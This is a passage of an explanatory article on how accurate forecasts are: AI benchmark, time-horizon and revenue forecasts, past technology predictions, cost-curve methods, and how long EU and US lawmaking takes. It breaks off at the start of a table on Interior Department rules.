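Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI progress, asked people to forecast the year ahead. Epoch AI analyzed the 421 responses. The table gives most of the results. Where OpenAI's o3 model raised a score while the survey was open, the table uses the higher score as the starting point.

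| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer desktop) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
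| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact. But the RE-Bench outcome comes from one model's results on five of the seven problems, and a better model might have made the forecast look too low. Forecasters overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified and underestimated them on OSWorld.

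The forecasters' worst benchmark error was on Cybench, where they expected scores to rise by 27 percentage points and the actual rise was 47. Epoch AI suggests two causes, based on the few dozen people who gave reasons. Some judged by how hard the tasks looked instead of extrapolating the trend. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test.

Percentage scores also limit how wrong a forecaster can be, because someone who predicts 88% can't be more than 12 points too low. Revenue has no upper limit, and the median revenue forecast was little more than half the actual figure.

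An outdated starting point explains some of that error. The survey gave the companies' combined revenue as $4.7 billion a year, but OpenAI's part of that figure dated from August 2024. By the end of 2024 the total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecaster expected revenue to grow to 3.4 times the survey's figure. Applying that multiple to $6.4 billion gives about $22 billion, which would have closed about 40% of the gap. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth, since revenue rose almost fivefold over the following year.

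Most respondents came from the AI Digest's newsletter and its followers on X, and nearly three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience of AI. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Even this group, which probably expected faster progress than almost anyone else, greatly underestimated how much customers would pay for AI. It also overestimated public concern about technology by a factor of three, perhaps because its members spent so much time around people who were worried about AI.

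Forecasters had a mixed record on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI rates the risks of its own models, and forecasters in the survey predicted whether those ratings would rise. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium and a 65% chance that the autonomy rating would rise. Both did. Forecasters gave only a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high, but it did too. Many had doubted that a model could give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons. These outcomes depend partly on OpenAI's decisions, so they are weaker evidence than a test score.

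The AI Digest ran a new survey for 2026, and a full set of scores will have to wait until the year is over.

### What a time horizon measures

Many recent forecasts are about METR's time horizons, which put weak and strong models on the same scale. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR first pays skilled professionals to do most of its tasks and takes an average of their successful times. It then has each AI model try every task six times, and fits a curve to the results. The curve can be written as

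p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds, t is how long the task takes a skilled human, and k sets how steeply p falls as t increases. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon, the task length at which p is 0.8, is h × 4^(−1/k).

OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, as tdo noted in *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a series of posts on LessWrong. Those numbers imply a k of about 0.8. The same curve would put GPT-5's 99% horizon at about half a minute, though METR doesn't publish that figure because measuring it would require many more very short tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, also found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% ones.

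METR calculates the 80% horizon from a fitted curve with only two adjustable numbers, so it depends partly on results for tasks of other lengths. In a January 2026 note on the method's limitations, METR pointed out that improving on tasks a model rarely completes can lower its 80% horizon. The extra successes flatten the curve, and a flatter curve reaches 80% at a shorter task.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish them much faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, not the model's chance of success on each one. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR compares a model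 with someone new to a project, because an experienced employee would already know the code and finish sooner.

The 50% horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, but in November 2026 METR estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months. In early 2026 a forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, had already put growth at about the newer rate and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. It argued that companies had been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, and could not keep increasing it that fast. METR's November estimate shows no slowdown so far.

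The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make the human times for those tasks too short and could make the doubling time wrong as well.

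Equal growth in time horizons may not mean equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were nearly all equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Anyone who extends METR's trend assumes that each future doubling will be about as easy as past ones.

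### Forecasts for the end of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them to forecast the longest 80% time horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. The record at the time was 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public.

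On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. This was already above the public's forecast for December. A horizon 10% longer would pass the experts' forecast, so all three medians are very likely too low.

No later measurement of the 80% horizon seems to be public, though two larger figures are easy to mistake for such a measurement. Kinniment and colleagues found in November that public models reach a 50% horizon of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September, but he estimated it from models' scores on other benchmarks.

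Some of the panel's error was in judging what AI could already do. METR needs at least a week or two to evaluate a model and may take much longer to publish the result, so Mythos Preview had probably passed 1.5 hours by the time the survey opened, or soon after.

The panel's longer-range forecasts are harder to explain. Going from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 in December implies a doubling time of about seven months, close to the long-run trend. But the median expert did not expect the 80% horizon to reach eight hours until 2030. Growth from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight at the end of 2030 would mean a doubling time of a little over three years. Superforecasters expected eight hours in 2028, and the public in 2037. If the 80% horizon had kept doubling every 3.6 months from its May level, it would have reached eight hours in about five months. At the old rate, it would take less than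 ten months.

Experts were in effect predicting that a trend of several years would almost stop within months. They may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, such as shortages of chips or electricity. They may also have doubted that anyone could measure such a long horizon.

Forecasters can also overreact to a surprise. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey and now works at METR, predicted that the 50% horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40. In February METR estimated about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) then called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the year-end figure would pass 100 hours.

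So far the January forecast looks better. If the figure, measured at 27 hours in November, keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will be about 35 hours at the end of December, within Cotra's original range. The comparison is rough because METR has changed its tasks, and Cotra had doubted that METR could build tasks hard enough to measure the year-end figure.

### Benchmarks that expire before the forecast does

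A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. Tier 4 is the hardest part of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark. At its launch in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

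Many forecasts span more than those 14 months. Someone who predicted in July 2025 that models would reach 95% on Tier 4 in 2030 was wrong by about four years. But if asked only for the score in 2030, the same person would look almost perfectly accurate. Asking when models will reach a given score avoids this problem.

The expert panel made a similar error on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. In late 2025 the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 33% predicted for 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

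But that test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2's 33% was five problems, and 14% would have been about two. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. A model with a true success rate of 20% would solve five or more of 15 about one time in six, so luck may account for some of the gap.

METR is also running out of tasks long enough to test the newest models. Long tasks are expensive to time because someone has to pay a professional to work on each one for a day or more. When it expanded its collection in January 2026, METR had human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, and it estimated the rest. Cotra notes that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. It has since added harder ones, which allowed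 it to report 27 hours.

METR had the same difficulty evaluating Anthropic's strongest models. In June 2026 it ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on what the model could do. Its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 relied mainly on existing trends and on information from Anthropic, which supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR added a few tests of its own.

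For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators much more internal information but then removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but outsiders can't score a forecast against evidence they can't see. Withheld evidence may therefore become a bigger obstacle than the shortage of hard tasks.

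Very long tasks are also hard to define. Cotra argues that few software tasks are truly a year long, because a team can divide most large projects into pieces that take days or weeks. If so, a model that reliably completes two-week tasks might make progress on projects of almost any size by dividing them among copies of itself. A model with a one-year horizon could then do little more than one with a horizon of a few weeks. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing up a large project well is itself a long task.

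Epoch AI tries to get around saturation by combining many benchmarks into a single index, so that new tests can replace expired ones. But a single number can hide differences between skills. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra led the index when it came out, with 166 points to 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but trailed on software engineering, 164 to 167.

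### From benchmarks to work and revenue

A forecaster could predict benchmark scores perfectly and still not know how much AI will change the economy. Most benchmarks use tasks with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. Companies can train models on such tasks by rewarding correct answers, but it is harder to reward a good choice of research topic.

METR's November update included some tasks that need judgement, and the models did worse on them. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

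Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tried six models, including the two highest-scoring on its index, on real tasks from its staff's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

Naam makes the broadest case that benchmarks mislead, using data that OpenAI and Google have published on their employees' use of AI. By his figures, models' 80% horizon on this work was about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google, compared with his estimate of 26.7 hours for the best model on METR's tasks. That comparison mixes different models, but when he matched them, the benchmark figure was still 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's.

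The exact size of this gap is uncertain because the benchmark side of the comparison is Naam's own estimate and real work includes requests that nobody could complete. If more than a fifth of employees' requests at every length were impossible or too vague, no model could reach 80%. Naam discusses this objection. But a gap of 33 times is too large to ignore, and it agrees with what METR and Epoch AI found on less tidy work.

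Other evidence suggests that better models help people much more in practice. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot experiment in which people had eight hours to make a program run faster, using one of two randomly assigned Claude models. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. AI should help most on this kind of task, because a program's running time is easy to measure.

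AI revenue is the clearest case of an economic effect that came faster than forecasters expected. But revenue measures what customers pay, which may be more or less than they gain. A company can pay for AI for a year before it knows whether its staff are getting more done. Forecasts of revenue, test scores and productivity can therefore be wrong in different directions. An official who wants to know how soon AI will affect jobs needs forecasts about jobs.

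### Short-run accuracy and views on long-run risk

Governments also want to know whose warnings about AI to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute designed its 2022 tournament partly to test whether the people who forecast the next few years best also agreed about the long run. It compared participants' accuracy on the settled questions with the probabilities they had given to various catastrophes by 2100. Every correlation was close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

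The AI Digest survey had similar results. People who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 also expected faster progress on benchmarks. Those who gave later dates scored slightly better overall, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Neither result shows that short-run skill is irrelevant to long-run judgement. The tournament had only 38 settled questions, many of them about unlikely events, so luck could have hidden a modest link. The AI questions were also so closely related that anyone generally optimistic about AI would have done well on all of them. Two people can also agree about next year's models but disagree about whether governments could control much stronger ones.

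The next large group of tournament questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. In 2022 the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the domain experts 9%.

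## Retrospective studies of technology predictions

Technology in general doesn't arrive sooner than people predict, although AI has mostly advanced faster than forecasters expected since 2022. Researchers who have graded old forecasts have usually found that more than half were wrong, often because the predicted invention came late or not at all. Forecasts about computers have been more accurate than most.

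### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, listed a hundred technical innovations they considered very likely by 2000. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel of eight experts rate each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for an absurd one. A 3 meant the innovation might still happen. A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

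Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, reports that about 45% of the forecasts were judged correct. The best-rated forecasts included widespread business use of computers and satellite broadcasts direct to people's homes. Among the worst were human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. Forecasts about computers and communications were about 80% correct, while no other field did better than about 50%. Albright's explanation is that computing and communications had already been getting cheaper and more capable for some time by 1967, and continued to do so.

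Kahn and Wiener expected to do much better. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the forecasts, which Muehlhauser takes to mean they expected about that share to come true.

However, the list is a poor test of whether technology arrives sooner than expected. A forecast that something will exist by 2000 is equally correct if it appears in 1970 or 1999, and inventions that forecasters omitted don't count against them. The economist John Kay addressed pace more directly in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998). He judged that someone who in 1966 had projected past progress in materials, transport and medicines would have expected far more than happened, and would have expected too little only in electronics. This is one writer's judgement, not a count, but it is consistent with Albright's conclusion that computing was unusual.

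### Accuracy by method and horizon

The Tauri Group, an American consultancy, applied a stricter test when it graded technology forecasts for the US Department of Defense. A forecast succeeded if its date was wrong by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. An event predicted in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003. The group checked 310 forecasts in its first project and 1,055 in a 2012 extension, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

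The published study from this work is Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. About 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer-range ones did. Of nine forecast characteristics, only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference. Forecasters who used numerical trends were best at predicting when something would happen, while experts were best at predicting whether it would happen.

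Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, applied the same 30% rule to 435 forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. They came from reports published between 1964 and 2000 and covered technology as well as subjects such as population and the economy. About 35% of all the forecasts succeeded, and 37% of those about technology. This time the success rate hardly changed with the horizon, from 34% at ten years to 36% beyond 20 years. But the rule allows a ten-year forecast an error of three years either way and a 30-year forecast an error of nine, so the success rate would stay constant if errors grew in proportion to the horizon.

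Mullins again found that forecasts based on numerical trends succeeded more often (48%) than those based on expert opinion (16%). The comparison is weaker than it looks, because nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report by the research organisation RAND, and half of the trend forecasts were United Nations projections of urban and rural population. Mullins also concluded that every method beat an uninformed guess, which would succeed 21% of the time. The statistical test doesn't support this for expert opinion, because it could show only that a method was worse than guessing, not that it was better.

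Both studies found that forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early, but in Mullins' data this applies only to events that had happened. Of the 423 forecasts in the statistical analysis, 236 had an actual date to compare with the predicted one. Most of the other 187 events had presumably not happened by the time of the study. If an event predicted for 2000 had not happened by 2018, the forecast was at least 18 years too early, but the average leaves that error out. Among the experts' forecasts, the 19 events that happened came about six years sooner than predicted on average, but another 39 had not happened. Across all the forecasts, predictions were probably too early more often than too late.

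A more generous grading rule gives much higher scores. For *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020, and ten senior US Army scientists graded them. A technology counted if, anywhere in the world, it was on sale, was in experimental use or had passed tests as a complete system, and a forecast could earn partial credit. The average score was 76%, with 87% for information technologies and 65% for physical ones such as weapons and vehicles. The scores included no penalty for technologies the forecasts failed to foresee, which Kott and Perconti consider perhaps the study's most serious limitation.

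| Study | Forecasts | Horizon | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 | 33 years | Judges agreed it had happened by 2000 | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Hundreds | Up to 10 years | Within 30% of the horizon | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | Hundreds | 11 years or more | Within 30% of the horizon | 14% |
| Mullins | 435 | 10 years or more | Within 30% of the horizon | 35% |
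| Kott and Perconti | 81 | 20–30 years | Available anywhere by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |

Because the studies used such different rules, their success rates can't show which forecasters were most skilful. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, adds that most old forecasts have no stated probability and many are too vague to grade. One from 1964 predicted that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. The finding that forecasts about information technology succeeded more often is harder to dismiss, because Albright, Fye and colleagues, and Kott and Perconti all found it despite their different rules.

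### Predictions of human-level AI

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Computers in 1985 could not do this. People often cite Simon's well-known forecast as evidence that AI researchers are always too optimistic.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, 62 by experts and 33 by non-experts. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. Of the experts, 34% predicted that human-level AI was 16 to 25 years away, as did 39% of the non-experts. Fifteen of the predictions had already failed, and their time horizons were similar to those of the rest. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise added nothing to these forecasts. They thought one reason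 was that nobody predicting human-level AI gets quick feedback on their accuracy, which helps forecasters improve.

The study found that experts disagreed widely, but it can't measure how accurate they were as a group. Only the earliest predicted dates had passed by 2012, so the only predictions that could be graded were ones that had failed. The median predicted year was 2030, which is still in the future.

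The collection also over-represents optimists. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* removed duplicates and other doubtful entries, which left 65 predictions. All six from before 1980 gave unusually early dates for human-level AI. People who made public statements also gave dates about ten years earlier than similar people who answered surveys, perhaps because bold predictions are more worth announcing. A 1970s survey by the British AI researcher Donald Michie suggested that most computer scientists did not expect human-level AI by 2014, so Simon was not typical of the field.

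Armstrong and Sotala also consider progress that comes from sustained work fairly predictable, with Moore's law as the extreme case, and progress that needs a new insight much less so. Their example of an insight is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. They note that mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve a major problem.

### Self-driving cars and the game of Go

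In the 2010s, carmakers and technology companies made many predictions about self-driving cars. Ford said in 2016 that it would have a fully autonomous car in commercial service by 2021, but in 2022 it closed the venture developing the technology. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said in 2019 that the company would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but it had none that year.

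Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, did open a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in 2020. By 2026 robotaxis were carrying paying passengers in several American and Chinese cities, though only within set areas, and most people still drove themselves. Someone who predicted in 2015 that a driverless taxi would be running somewhere by 2020 was right, but not someone who expected to have no use for a driving licence by then. The technology worked years before it was common, because a company must also show that its cars are safe in each new city, obtain permits and pay for a fleet.

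By contrast, computers beat top Go players earlier than predicted. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, guessed that a machine would need about ten more years to beat a top professional. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo did it in 2016. A Go program can win a match without permits or customers, so nothing delayed the win once the software was good enough.

A retrospective study's conclusions also depend on whose predictions it collects. *Futurism's Track Record*, a forum post by someone who had tracked down many old predictions, gives the impression that educated opinion greatly underestimates what will become possible, while futurists judge this better but expect it too soon. The post doesn't score the predictions, but the pattern it describes may explain why people who collect sceptics' predictions reach the opposite conclusion from people who collect enthusiasts'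 predictions.

### Forecasting costs from past costs

Forecasters can avoid many of these difficulties by predicting a number, such as the cost of a solar panel, from its own history. There are two common ways to do this. In its general form, Moore's law assumes that cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, assumes that cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. In symbols:

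Moore's law: cost = A · e^(−gt)

Wright's law: cost = B · x^(−w)

Here t is time, x is the total number of units ever produced, g and w set how quickly cost falls, and A and B are constants. For space launches, *From Sputnik to Starship* estimates w at 0.34, with x as the total payload capacity ever launched. Each doubling of x therefore cuts the cost per kilogram by 21%, since 2^(−0.34) is about 0.79.

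If each doubling of cumulative production cuts cost by 21%, and production doubles every five years, cost falls by about 4.6% a year, and Moore's law fits just as well as Wright's law. Their predictions differ only if the growth rate of production changes. If cumulative production starts to double every two and a half years, Wright's law predicts that cost will fall by 9% a year, while Moore's law still predicts 4.6%.

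Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested both laws on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. They fitted each law to the data available at a past date, then compared its forecasts with what happened. Wright's law did slightly better. The difference was small because production of nearly every technology had grown at a fairly steady rate, which makes the two laws almost the same. For the same reason, the data can't show whether buying more of a technology makes it improve faster, as Wright's law suggests. The test also used actual production figures, whereas someone forecasting the future with Wright's law must forecast production too.

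*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the laws usually erred in the same direction and by a similar amount, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

### How quickly the range widens

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, calculated how far such forecasts are likely to miss. They used data on 53 technologies and treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

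y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of cost, μ is the average yearly change (the drift), and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. Each year's cost starts from the previous year's, so the effect of a shock lasts. If a shortage raises the cost by 20%, a forecaster using this model expects the cost to fall at the usual rate from the higher level. A forecaster who fits a fixed trend line instead expects the whole increase to disappear.

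The forecaster takes today's value and adds the average past change for each year ahead. For a forecast τ years ahead, based on m past yearly changes, the variance of the error is approximately

K²(τ + τ²/m)

The first term, K²τ, comes from future shocks, which accumulate year by year. The second, K²τ²/m, comes from error in the estimated drift. This error repeats every year, so it matters more the further ahead one looks, but a longer record reduces it.

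Suppose a product costs $100, its cost has been falling by 10% a year, K is 0.15, and the forecaster has ten past changes. At two years, the bracket in the formula is 2 + 4/10, or 2.4. At ten years, it is 10 + 100/10, or 20. The standard deviation of the error is K times the square root of these numbers, which gives 0.23 and 0.67. If the shocks follow a normal distribution, the forecasts are:

| Horizon | Central forecast | 95% range |
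|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $81 | $51 to $128 |
| 10 years | $35 | $9 to $130 |

The top of the range is 2.5 times the bottom at two years and 14 times at ten. The upper limit hardly changes, because growing uncertainty offsets the expected fall. Nagy and colleagues' forecast for home solar electricity, based on data ending in 2009, has the same pattern. They expected 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11.

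The real uncertainty is somewhat greater. Farmer and Lafond found signs that a shock in one year tends to carry over into the next, and they extended the model to allow for this. The forecaster also has to estimate K from the same short record, so they multiply the expected squared error by (m − 1)/(m − 3). This multiplier is two with five past changes and infinite with three. Epoch AI's current series for the price-performance of AI chips covers three years, so on yearly data it is too short for this method to give a ten-year range.

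Some technologies have no useful trend to extrapolate. Farmer and Lafond note that the price of solar modules fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013. By contrast, the price of coal fluctuated for 150 years without a lasting fall, and nuclear electricity became two or three times more expensive. For several decades, experts forecast US nuclear costs at about a third of the actual figure.

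Experts have also underestimated technological progress. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition* (2021), Meng, Way and colleagues compared experts' past forecasts for six energy technologies with forecasts from models based on Moore's and Wright's laws, and checked both against actual costs in 2019. The models' central forecasts were closer, and their ranges contained the true cost much more often. But both experts and models underestimated progress in almost every case. Meng and colleagues suggest that government policies and market changes had transformed the energy industry in ways that earlier data could not reflect.

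### Amara's law

People often explain such errors with Amara's law, the saying that people overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. It is attributed to Roy Amara, who ran a research organisation called the Institute for the Future.

No study described here tests the saying directly, and the closest evidence gives it little support. If the saying applied to dates, short-range forecasts would tend to place events too early and long-range ones too late. Mullins found no link between a forecast's horizon and the direction of its error, though the sample had no forecasts shorter than ten years. Kahn and Wiener mostly expected too much over 33 years, while the AI Digest's respondents expected too little growth in AI revenue over a single year.

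Self-driving cars fit the first half of the saying, and the internet after the crash of technology shares in 2000 arguably fits both halves. But examples are easy to find because the saying doesn't define the short run, the long run or the effect. Testing it properly would require many forecasts of the same quantity, such as a product's sales, made both two and 20 years ahead.

### Making AI forecasts that can be checked

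"Human-level AI by 2035" has the same fault as the 1964 forecast of reliable weather predictions, because people could disagree in 2035 about whether it had come true. A forecaster could instead make a narrower prediction that someone can grade, such as the date by which METR will report an 80% time horizon of 40 hours, and say how to grade it if METR stops publishing the measure.

The range should also widen with the horizon. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, METR's long-run and recent doubling times for the 50% time horizon give:

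| Date | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| November 2027 | 89 hours | 272 hours |
| November 2028 | 291 hours | 2,743 hours |

The higher figure is three times the lower one after a year and more than nine times after two. Even this range is too narrow, since it allows for only two possible trends and no shocks.

These simple projections also provide a standard for judging experts. Someone who expects progress to slow can explain why, perhaps because of a chip shortage, and record their own forecast alongside the trend projection. Repeating this over many forecasts shows whether their judgement improves on the trend. Without that comparison, an expert who predicts rapid progress in a rapidly improving field may look skilful just for following the trend.

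Forecasts of what AI can do should be separate from forecasts of how much people will use it. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared American predictions with what happened and found them significantly less accurate about the effects of technology than about the technology itself.

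## How long laws take and how long technologies take to spread

The time needed to make a law varies widely. An average European Union (EU) law takes less than two years, an American workplace-safety standard takes nearly eight, and a legislature in a crisis can pass a major statute in a week or two. The argument for a pacing problem assumes that laws take years, which is true of many but not all. Whether a law takes too long depends on what happens in the meantime, and how fast a technology improves is often a poor predictor of that.

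### European Union laws

For most EU laws, the European Commission proposes a text, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have to agree on it. If they don't agree at first reading, the text goes to a second. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2024) calculated that, in the 2019 to 2024 parliamentary term, procedures took an average of 17 months if they ended at first reading and 39 months if they ended at second. In the previous term, the averages were 18 and 39 months, and the few texts that also needed a second reading in the Council averaged 40.

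Few procedures take more than three years. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Adoption of OLP acts* (2025), 86% of proposals passed at first reading in the 2019–2024 term and the other 14% at second. Weighting the average durations for first and second reading by these shares gives about 20 months.

That average combines small technical amendments with large, disputed laws. The EU's AI Act passed at first reading but still took more than three years. The average also leaves out the time the Commission spends preparing a proposal and any time between adoption and when companies have to comply.

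Governing a technology also takes more than passing a law. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports a mid-2024 survey of 29 European AI experts on what would keep AI law from going out of date. They broadly agreed that implementation and enforcement would matter more than a law's scope or technical detail. The group was small and included hardly anyone from industry, but if the experts were right, funding and staffing a regulator well may do more to help it keep up than giving it a new law.

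### US federal rules

In the United States, Congress often leaves the details of a law to federal agencies. An agency normally publishes a proposed rule, invites public comment and then issues a final version. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined 16 such rules and found that they took an average of about four years, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. In a letter to the White House budget director, Congressman Towns (2009) gave the averages by agency: about one year at the Securities and Exchange Commission, five and a half at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and seven at the Food and Drug Administration. Each average comes from only a handful of rules. The GAO also found that agencies kept little data on how long their rules took.

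The best long-term record of how much time rules take covers workplace safety. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) traced all 58 significant standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued between 1981 and 2010. They took between 15 months and about 19 years.

| Period | Standards issued | Average months from start to final rule | Average months from proposal to final rule |
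|---|---|---|---|
| 1980s | 24 | 70 | 30 |
| 1990s | 23 | 118 | 50 |
| 2000s | 10 | 91 | 36 |
| All, 1981–2010 | 58 | 93 | 39 |

These averages are too low in one respect, because they include only standards that OSHA finished. The agency had been working on a standard for silica dust since 1997 and still had not issued it when the GAO published its report 15 years later.

Experts and officials told the GAO that OSHA was slow because of added procedures, changing priorities and the demanding standard of evidence that courts applied. Outside pressure seems to speed it up. Congress or a court had set a timetable for nine of the 58 standards, and these took 55 months on average, compared with about 100 for the other 49. But Congress had also excused OSHA from some of the usual procedures for at least three of the nine, so the deadlines alone don't explain the difference.

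OSHA is an extreme case. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) reports a study by the campaign group Public Citizen, which found that economically significant rules took an average of about two and a half years from their first appearance on the government's regulatory agenda. These rules generally affect the economy by $100 million a year or more. Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* gives an average of 4.4 years for such rules when the agency asked for public views before drafting a proposal. Legal Planet notes that the extra consultation may not cause the delay, since agencies may choose it for rules that are already complicated or disputed.

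### The dispute over whether US rulemaking has slowed

In Gary Marchant's version of the pacing problem, law is getting slower while technology speeds up. Under a similar theory, which American legal scholars call ossification, courts, Congress and the White House have added so many requirements since the 1970s that federal agencies can no longer issue the rules the public needs in a reasonable time.

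In *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, Yackee and Yackee (2012) measured the time from proposal to final rule for 2,718 rules that the Department of the Interior issued between 1950 and 1990. They compared rules proposed before 1976 with those proposed later.

| Share of rules final within | Proposed 1950–1975 | Proposed 1976–1990 |
|---|---|---|
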